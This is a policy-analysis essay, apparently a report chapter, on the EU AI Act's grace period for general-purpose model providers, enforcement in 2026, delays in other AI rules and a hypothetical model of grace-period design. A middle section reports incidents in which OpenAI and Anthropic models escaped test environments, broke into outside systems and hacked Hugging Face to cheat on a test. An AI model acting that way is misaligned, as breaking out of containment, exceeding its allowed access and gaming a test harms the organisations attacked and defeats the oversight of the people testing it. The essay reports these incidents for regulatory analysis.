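On July 1, 2025, *AI model providers signing EU code of practice to get grace period* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a Commission presentation to EU governments that offered the code's signatories a grace period "due to delays and technical challenges". The code had been due in May but came out on July 10, three weeks before the duties began, so the leniency partly made up for the Commission's own lateness.

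The Commission worded the promise in two ways. In one version, the AI Office "will not consider" signatories to have broken their commitments if they don't carry out all of them immediately. In the other, from its guidance on signing, the office "will not necessarily consider" them to have done so. A company that had done nothing in its first months would apparently be safe under the first version, but under the second, officials could decide that it had broken its commitments.

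The guidance on signing dates from between July 10 and August 1, 2025, because in it the Commission describes the code as recently published and asks existing providers to sign before August 1. The firmer version is harder to date, so the Commission may have hedged a promise it had already made or firmed up a cautious one. The order probably mattered less to companies than the softer wording, which was in the instructions for signing.

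Neither wording contains an end date. The August 2026 date comes from the Commission's confirmation of the grace period, which Bertuzzi reported on July 22. The guidance on signing gives one example of a commitment that may take time, the cybersecurity measures in the safety chapter. Extra time can help there because a company may have to install new protections.

### What else signing offered

Several of the Commission's inducements had no end date. It would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the code. Developers that did not sign would have to report the measures they had taken and explain how these met the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the code. A developer that made this comparison would have to study the code closely anyway, so it would save less work by not signing.

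Outsiders could also expect more questions from officials, who would know less about how they were complying. This resembles the last row of the five-year example, in which higher scrutiny of outsiders leads a developer to join and stay.

Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, disputed that signing was the easier choice. He argued in a press release that the final code went beyond the Act and put signatories under a heavier burden, IAPP reported. For companies that agreed with him, signing was easier only if the extra scrutiny of non-signatories would be a greater burden, and in July 2025 nobody knew how much scrutiny there would be.

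The remaining inducements made joining less of a commitment. A provider can sign only one or two chapters and show in some other way that it complies with the rest of its duties. It can withdraw at any time. It can also sign at any time, whereas the Privacy Shield gave extra time only to companies that joined in its first two months. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and if it updates the code, signatories will have to decide whether to sign the new version. Some could therefore drop out of a stricter code without having to announce that they were leaving.

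### Who signed and who stayed out

About 26 companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter. That is a net loss of at least four, but the list doesn't show who left or why. Small companies can drop off such a list because they have closed or because the rules never applied to them.

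Most of the largest Western developers remained on it.

| Developer | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed the code |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused in July 2025 and had not joined |
| DeepSeek and other large Chinese developers | Not on the list |

Participation was therefore high, though incomplete, when weighted by the developers' importance. A count of signatories would suggest that the scheme had shrunk by about a sixth in a year, but losing OpenAI or Google would have mattered much more.

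Meta announced on July 18, 2025, that it would not sign the code, though it must still comply with the AI Act. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". A grace period can persuade a company that needs another year, but it has little to offer one that rejects the content of the rule, and neither of Meta's objections was about time.

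xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made the opposite choice from what cost alone might suggest. It accepted the chapter that applies only to the most advanced models and declined the two that apply to every provider. The option to sign a single chapter apparently brought it into the part of the code that matters most for severe risks. This resembles Gilligan's argument that unequal duties can bring in a reluctant member, although xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

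Leniency under the AI Act also did not protect companies from other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Chinese developers' absence is harder to interpret. They may object to the code, or they may expect Brussels to have little power over them. The AI Office does intend to monitor them, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies the office would watch.

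### Whether the offer brought companies in

The best argument that the good-faith offer mattered is that signing carried its own risk. A company that signed on August 1, 2025 made dozens of commitments, some of which it couldn't yet meet. Without the offer, it would have been breaking those commitments from the day it signed, while a company that didn't sign had none to break. The offer may therefore have removed an obstacle to signing, even if it gave signatories little that other companies lacked.

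The timing is consistent with the grace period having encouraged companies to sign the code. News of the grace period came out on July 1, and by July 22 OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI had committed to signing. AI providers had also asked for more time.

But these companies had reasons to sign even without any leniency. The code gave them an agreed way to show compliance, and if they had refused, they would have had to explain their own methods to a regulator that had warned it would ask more questions.

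Meta and xAI, the two largest Western holdouts, provide a limited test of whether the offer persuaded reluctant companies. Meta refused to sign and xAI declined two chapters, although both could have had the same good-faith treatment. Neither had changed its position by September 2026, a month after enforcement began. The offer probably helped companies that were already willing to sign and persuaded few others.

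A second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, suggests that a code can attract many signatories without a long lenient period. Its first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's labelling rules became applicable and enforceable on the same day, August 2, 2026, although providers of existing systems had until December to add machine-readable marks. The comparison with the code for AI models is loose because many more organisations can sign the labelling code, and labelling an image is easier than assessing the risks of a frontier model.

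### What the final text left out

Companies also gained changes to the code itself, which more than a thousand stakeholders had helped to draft from September 2024. After the final version appeared, five members of the European Parliament objected, including Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act. They alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency measures and accepted weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk.

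They also objected to the procedure. In a letter that Axel Voss, one of the five, posted online, they asked how the Commission could have made such significant changes without involving Parliament when most providers had reportedly received the full text. If that report is right, the companies deciding whether to join saw the final terms before the lawmakers who had written the underlying rule.

De Champris, an industry critic of the code, partly supports the lawmakers' account. He thought the code was still too prescriptive but acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined its safety and security measures. Like the lawmakers, he described a lighter text, though he welcomed the change that they saw as a loss. However, he complained that the copyright provisions had become worse for companies.

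Benifei said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and therefore had no excuse for not following the code. In his argument, providers received a softer text in exchange for taking part. These concessions make the effect of the grace period even harder to isolate, because companies received a lighter code and a promise of lenient enforcement in the same month. Comparing the code in 2026 with the July 2025 version would also miss the softening that came before the lenient year began.

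### From dialogue to formal requests

During the lenient year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks providers how they assess and reduce risks and clarifies what the rules require. It also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help them apply the code consistently. Both can help companies that are unsure what a commitment means, but they also give the signatories regular influence over how the regulator reads the code. A series of small, reasonable clarifications could weaken a commitment without changing its text.

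Shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The AI Office would continue the dialogues, perhaps more intensively, and might use its formal powers if the dialogues weren't enough.

That statement could describe either the base of an enforcement pyramid or the beginning of indefinite forbearance. The later record so far looks more like the pyramid.

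| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests |
| August 1 | Reuters reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies |
| August 2 | The Commission's enforcement powers took effect |
| August 24 | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| October | The Commission sought more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
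| December 4 | Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open within weeks |

The powers arrived on the date in the Act, although technology companies had pressed the Commission to delay enforcement. Unlike an agency with discretion over a deadline, the Commission didn't have to decide to end the leniency. Legislators would have had to act to extend it. They did postpone the Act's high-risk rules, but that change didn't affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

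The AI Office can demand documents, examine models, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

#### The first requests

The AI Office titled its August document "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose company represents providers in the EU, wrote that supervision until then had been "very cooperative". The office now assumed that companies had used the year to prepare their documentation and had either signed the code or found another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

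*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) separates the requests into copyright questions, sent to more than 30 companies, and security questions, sent to selected developers of the most advanced models. The security questions covered how the developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

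Some advanced developers received no security questions because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This could be a sensible use of limited staff, or a sign that companies can avoid formal requests by staying in informal talks. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether it spared signatories more often than others, as it had suggested it would.

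A request for information is a low-level enforcement step. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes it as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. The August requests show that the AI Office was willing to use its powers within weeks, but not that it would punish a signatory.

#### The agents that left their test environments

Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 were a more demanding test. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. The models then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

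The year of dialogue hadn't given the EU early warning of the OpenAI breach, at least by Benifei's account. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes his complaint that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. If Benifei is right, either that duty didn't cover the breach, or OpenAI had not yet met it when it announced the breach.

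ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission first talked to both companies. They handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The German press had covered the news by October 9, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this move from talks to formal requests when voluntary answers fall short.

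In early December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received". A decision to investigate would go beyond anything the AI Office had done by then, but it would not be a finding that either company had broken the law.

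Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not protect them from this scrutiny. Borak also mentions hacking by a Meta model among the incidents that preceded the August requests. Meta may have received questions about it too, but no public evidence shows that the AI Office has treated Meta more strictly than the signatories. If companies outside the code never visibly face greater scrutiny, others will have less reason to fear staying outside.

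### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may lack the power to punish the two companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, sets out the argument against the Commission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider, for these purposes, is a company that places a general-purpose model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. If the duties begin only then, they don't apply to an unreleased model in a laboratory, however dangerous it is.

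People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen also maintained that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She had an interest in saying so, since she would otherwise have had to admit that the EU's new powers didn't cover the summer's most alarming events.

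The Act's notification requirement supports her. Once a provider knows that a model still in development will fall into the Act's most advanced category, it has to inform the Commission, so at least one duty begins before release. That doesn't settle whether the duties to assess risks and secure the model also begin then. A lawyer for the companies could argue that legislators mentioned development only where they meant to cover it.

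The facts of each test may also matter. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market when OpenAI ran the test, it would be harder to describe as a model in development. The other OpenAI model and Anthropic's could raise a different question.

Both companies disclosed their incidents before August 2, 2026, so the break-ins happened during the year without enforcement. The Commission may therefore have to establish that it can penalise conduct from that year, as well as that the Act covered the conduct. The companies could also invoke the good-faith promise, but it would be a poor fit for cases where models broke into other people's systems, because the Commission made it to companies that needed time to put commitments into practice.

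If the narrow reading of the Act prevails, ending the grace period on time will do little about this danger, because the rule being enforced doesn't cover it. The safety chapter might still require more of signatories than the Act does, but they can withdraw, and the fines are for breaches of the Act.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

By mid-2026 the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, about one for each company that received a request in August. McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began.

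A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, according to the European Commission.

A deadline means less when the office enforcing it has few staff. An office that can read every company's answers but examine only a few models will tend to check documents, as the American officials who ran the Privacy Shield did. The security questions partly address this concern because they cover protections that an official can't see on a website. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. However, the office can get a written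 answer to that question more easily than it can test the environment itself.

### Evidence that is still missing

Four months after the leniency ended, the public record contained requests but no findings. It did not show how many of the code's commitments each signatory had met by August 2, 2026, or whether the company that needed extra time for its cybersecurity had used that time. The AI Office gets most of its information from confidential exchanges. Outside researchers can assess the safety policies that companies publish, but they can't confirm from those policies how a company tests its models.

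Comparing signatories with non-signatories won't show whether the code improved compliance, because Meta is the only large Western developer that refused to sign any of it. Even if Meta complied with the Act as well as Google did, the Act might have been enough without the code, or Meta might have felt obliged to match the standard the code had set.

The first decision about a signatory that had not fully implemented the code would be more informative. It would show whether officials still read "not necessarily" as a reason to wait after August 2026 and, if they don't, whether a company withdraws. An investigation of the escaped agents might not show this, because it could depend on the research exemption rather than the code.

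The approach will be tested twice more in 2027. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2, when the last of the Act's leniency ends. The AI Office must also review the code by about July. If it proposes a stricter version, companies will have to decide whether to sign again, this time with the Commission's enforcement powers in effect.

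## Delays, waivers and voluntary pledges in other AI rules

An amendment postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, schools and law enforcement, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies did not have to sign anything to get the extra time, and South Korea and Colorado have also given companies more time without asking for anything in return.

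| Rule | Original date | Date as of December 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Standards and national authorities weren't ready |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | The same |
| EU marks on AI-generated content, for existing systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Providers needed time to adapt |
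| Fines under South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | January 2027, unless the government extends the suspension | Companies needed time to prepare |
| Colorado's AI law | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Lawmakers wanted time to revise it |

### The standards that didn't arrive

The EU justified the delay mainly by arguing that companies lacked harmonised standards, which are technical documents that explain how to meet a legal requirement. The law presumes that a company following one complies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

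Many national governments were late too. They had until August 2, 2025 to name a contact point for enforcement, but only eight had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, Yicai reported.

Without standards, a company has to guess what the law requires and may have to redo the work later. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), argued that keeping the original date didn't justify the extra cost. Such a delay can make compliance cheaper, as preparation does in the five-year example, but only if the standards arrive.

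Opponents of a delay had started organising before the Commission proposed one. The *Open letter* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had the support of 52 organisations, experts and academics who wanted the Commission to focus on enforcing the Act. In January 2026 the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the EU's own data protection supervisor expressed concern about the delay because AI was changing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

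The delay also disappointed Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave the EU more time. If she is right, companies will face much the same burden in 2027 as in 2026.

#### A start date tied to the standards

According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the data protection authorities questioned whether a movable deadline would give companies legal certainty. Lawmakers dropped the movable deadline and made the latest dates fixed.

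The trigger could have brought the rules into force earlier, but only one standard was finished by October 2026, so the latest dates might well have applied anyway. The fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't make anyone finish the standards. The amendment's preamble says the Commission should have support ready "in due time" to avoid further delays, but sets no consequence if it doesn't. Lawmakers could therefore face the same choice again in late 2027. The pension funds' clearing exemption was extended repeatedly in a similar situation.

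### What else the amendment changed

Postponing the start date also exempted more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring system first sold in early 2027, for example, would have had to comply under the original date but is now exempt.

The amendment makes clear that selling a single unit before the date is enough to exempt a design. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2035. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The exemption resembles the one for America's old coal plants, but it should wear off faster because software companies change their products more often than utilities rebuild power plants. It still gives companies a reason to delay improvements that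 might count as significant.

Lawmakers also weakened a rule that had already applied for more than a year. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. The data protection authorities had recommended keeping the original requirement.

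Their objections had more effect on registration. The Commission wanted to let companies skip registering systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they judge not to be high-risk. The authorities warned that this would encourage companies to claim undeserved exemptions. The final law keeps the duty but asks for less information. However, the register won't open until the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026).

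EDRi (2026) objected in April that the amendment would seriously weaken the oversight powers of bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the final text, these bodies must request AI Act documents through market surveillance authorities, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2, 2026. Lawmakers who reopen a law to move a date can change anything else in it, and here they both weakened and strengthened it.

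### Four months to mark AI-generated content

The AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. A four-month extension for meeting this requirement covered only existing systems, and organisations that publish deepfakes got no extra time to label them.

A company didn't have to sign the labelling code to get the four months, so the leniency can't explain why companies signed. As with the code for general-purpose models, companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show compliance, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), and enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow those measures, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

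About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and 266 by November 18, according to the European Commission (2026). Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose AI models but signed this one, so it doesn't reject all codes of practice. Amazon and xAI, which had signed all or part of the general-purpose code, weren't on the list.

The total overstates participation. Fourteen of the 266 entries are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, and about half of the early signatories were small, recently founded companies. Still, companies kept joining after the preparation period ended and the rules became enforceable.

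### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government suspended fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the suspension is worth little to a large developer. The government also said it would investigate companies during this period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

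Eight months later, companies were still unsure what the law required. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the government's help desk concerned the duty to disclose the use of AI. Companies were also confused about which systems count as "high-impact", despite detailed government guidelines. The enquiries show that some companies were trying to prepare, but not how many had done nothing.

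In December 2026, a month before the suspension was due to end, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it. The federation argued that fining companies before the detailed criteria were settled would cause confusion, according to ET News, a Korean newspaper. Small companies and start-ups also said they weren't ready. The government had not announced a decision.

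With many companies unprepared at the deadline, the government faces the choice that Kydland and Prescott described.

### Colorado's law, rewritten before it applied

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing decisions. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged lawmakers to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

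Colorado legislators couldn't agree on a revision to the state's AI Act, so in August 2025 they delayed its start date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and drops the general duty of care.

Colorado's original duties therefore never applied to anyone. The EU's delay left most of its high-risk requirements in place, whereas Colorado's gave lawmakers time to remove the central duty. This softened Colorado's rules in a lasting way, although supporters of the new law could argue that the original was unworkable. Neither side can cite experience with the original duties.

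### Waivers for testing AI products

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify particular federal rules while it tests a product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. The bill has not become law.

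Under a 2024 law, Utah's AI office can agree to reduce a company's fines or give it time to fix violations. These agreements last up to a year and can be extended once. In a trial announced in January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without punishment under the rules the state has waived, as long as they report regularly.

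These programmes require something in return for leniency, as EPA's audit policy does. They also give the state product information it might not otherwise get. But they mostly suit companies applying AI in a regulated trade such as medicine, not developers of frontier models. No one has yet compared companies that received waivers with similar ones that didn't.

A grace period gives a company time to prepare for a rule, while a waiver can test whether the rule is needed. If a trial goes well, the state may reasonably change or drop the rule for everyone, but the regulator should decide beforehand what results would justify that.

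### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting on the models' limitations. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September and Apple in July 2024.

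Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

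The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety in advanced AI, signed the commitments in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company that signed then, scored just 37 percent, so the type of company seems to matter more than the date it signed. This is probably a selection effect, since the largest developers already had safety teams and more reason to publish safety reports. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments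 better.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that is impossible given the company scores it reports.) Some of these companies may have kept good security secret. Others mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

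The same problem inflated the best result, an average of 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce either and scored well by default. The other eight averaged 84 percent.

A company could score low without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. The study also didn't measure what companies were doing before they signed, so a high score may not be a result of the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report explaining what they changed six months after signing.

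### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after the summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

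Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a framework would score if it matched the best company on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap suggests that companies could promise much more using existing methods. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The study scored companies' written frameworks, so their actual practices could be better or worse than the scores suggest.

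Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their voluntary commitments in later versions without clear justification.

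Some laws now rely on these frameworks. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to test every model for a particular danger clearly breaks its promise if it skips the test, but one that promises to test "as appropriate" may not. Fining companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. The EU's code reduces this problem by specifying what a signatory's framework must cover.

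### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that this amounted to licensing in practice.

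A developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer, as in the last row of the five-year example. But that example assumes the terms are clear, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what companies have agreed to or whether the testing has made any model safer.

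### How often the dates moved and what free promises achieved

The table of delays at the start of this section includes only rules that governments relaxed, so it makes AI deadlines look less reliable than they are. The AI Act's first bans took effect on time in February 2025, as did its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 and the power to fine their providers in August 2026. California's law on frontier developers and Texas's AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026. Of the six AI Act dates discussed here, three held, two moved by a year or more, and one moved by four months, but only for existing systems.

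In the EU, the dates that moved furthest depended on standards bodies and national governments that had missed their own deadlines. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, and it had a code ready, though late. Colorado's date moved because lawmakers disagreed about what the law should require, and finished standards would not have settled that disagreement.

The commitments that 16 companies made to the White House were voluntary and unenforced, and the companies did most where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect employees who might steal or misuse its models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government access to their models for testing.

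## Designing a grace period for frontier AI oversight

A regulator that offers a one-year grace period accepts weaker protection now in the hope of stronger protection later. A hypothetical example shows how confident the regulator should be that the grace period will end on schedule.

### Five developers over five years

Suppose five developers each create one unit of risk a year, or 25 units together over five years. A strict rule removes 60 percent of each member's risk, but only three developers join, so it removes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units a year, or 9.0 over the five years. The regulator could instead begin with a grace year that removes only 30 percent of each member's risk but attracts all five developers. That year removes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units, and the five-year total depends on what happens afterwards.

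| Policy and outcome | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule from the start, three members | 1.8 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Grace year, then the strict rule with all five | 1.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Grace year, then the strict rule, and two leave | 1.5 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Grace year, then the rule stays soft | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

During the grace year, five developers each doing half of what the strict rule requires do nearly as much in total as three doing all of it. If two developers leave when the strict rule takes effect, the regulator is only slightly worse off than if it had never been lenient. Keeping the rule soft does more damage, because the three developers that would have accepted the strict rule keep doing less.

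Let $p$ be the chance that the strict rule arrives and everyone stays, and suppose the rule otherwise stays soft. The expected total with a grace year is

$$13.5p + 7.5(1 - p) = 7.5 + 6p,$$

which exceeds 9.0 once $p$ passes one in four.

The deadline must be more likely to hold for the grace year to be the better choice when early years matter more. If the first year counts as much as the next four together, the strict rule scores 14.4, and the grace year scores 18.0 if the deadline holds and 12.0 if it doesn't. The grace year is then better only if the deadline has more than a two in five chance of holding. If risk instead doubles every year as models become more capable, the first year matters so little that a chance of about one in five is enough.

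The number of developers that the leniency recruits matters more than either adjustment. If it brings in one extra developer instead of two, it is worthwhile only if the deadline has a better than five in eight chance of holding. If it brings in nobody, the best possible total is 8.1, so the regulator loses at least 0.9 units. The EU's 2025 offer may have recruited almost nobody, since Meta stayed out and the other large developers had good reasons to sign anyway.

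A regulator also can't improve recruitment and credibility separately. In the earlier example of one developer's costs, the developer signed because it doubted the deadline.

### When one developer creates most of the risk

Now suppose one careless developer creates 3 units of risk a year and the other four create half a unit each, so the total is still 5. The rules remove the same percentages as before, and the strict rule still attracts three members. The result depends on whether the careless developer is one of them.

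| When the careless developer joins | Strict rule | Grace year, deadline holds | Grace year, rule stays soft | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if there is a grace year | 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | None |
| With or without a grace year | 12.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 | More than 3 in 4 |
| Never | 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | More than 5 in 8 |

If the careless developer will join only under a lenient rule, a grace year is better than a strict rule, even if the soft rule is never tightened. This is the strongest case for trading strictness for participation, but it assumes that the careless developer cuts its risk by 30 percent. If the developer signs and changes nothing, a permanently soft rule removes only 3.0 units, less than the 4.5 that the strict rule would have removed without that developer. A regulator can't tell which has happened unless it can check the developer's work.

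If the careless developer never joins, no version of the scheme removes more than 5.4 of the 25 units. The regulator would do better to spend its effort on binding that developer by law than on adjusting the terms for the other four.

### How frontier AI differs from banks and factories

Because few firms develop frontier AI, a grace period is easier to supervise but harder to end. One office can track every signatory's progress. But if two of the largest developers are unprepared on the last day, the regulator may be reluctant to act against either. The EU's free carbon allowances for industry are a closer guide to this problem than studies of thousands of plants or websites.

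AI models also change faster than power plants do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he contrasted that speed with the slowness of political institutions. A year of leniency therefore covers models that nobody had trained when the regulator granted it. Company-wide protections, such as computer security, carry over from one model to the next, but regulators may learn little about a model from tests of its predecessor.

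Some of the harm may also be permanent. A bank can rebuild its capital, but a developer can't recover stolen model weights or take back a model that people have downloaded. That is a reason to count the first year more heavily, as in the calculation above, and to limit what leniency covers.

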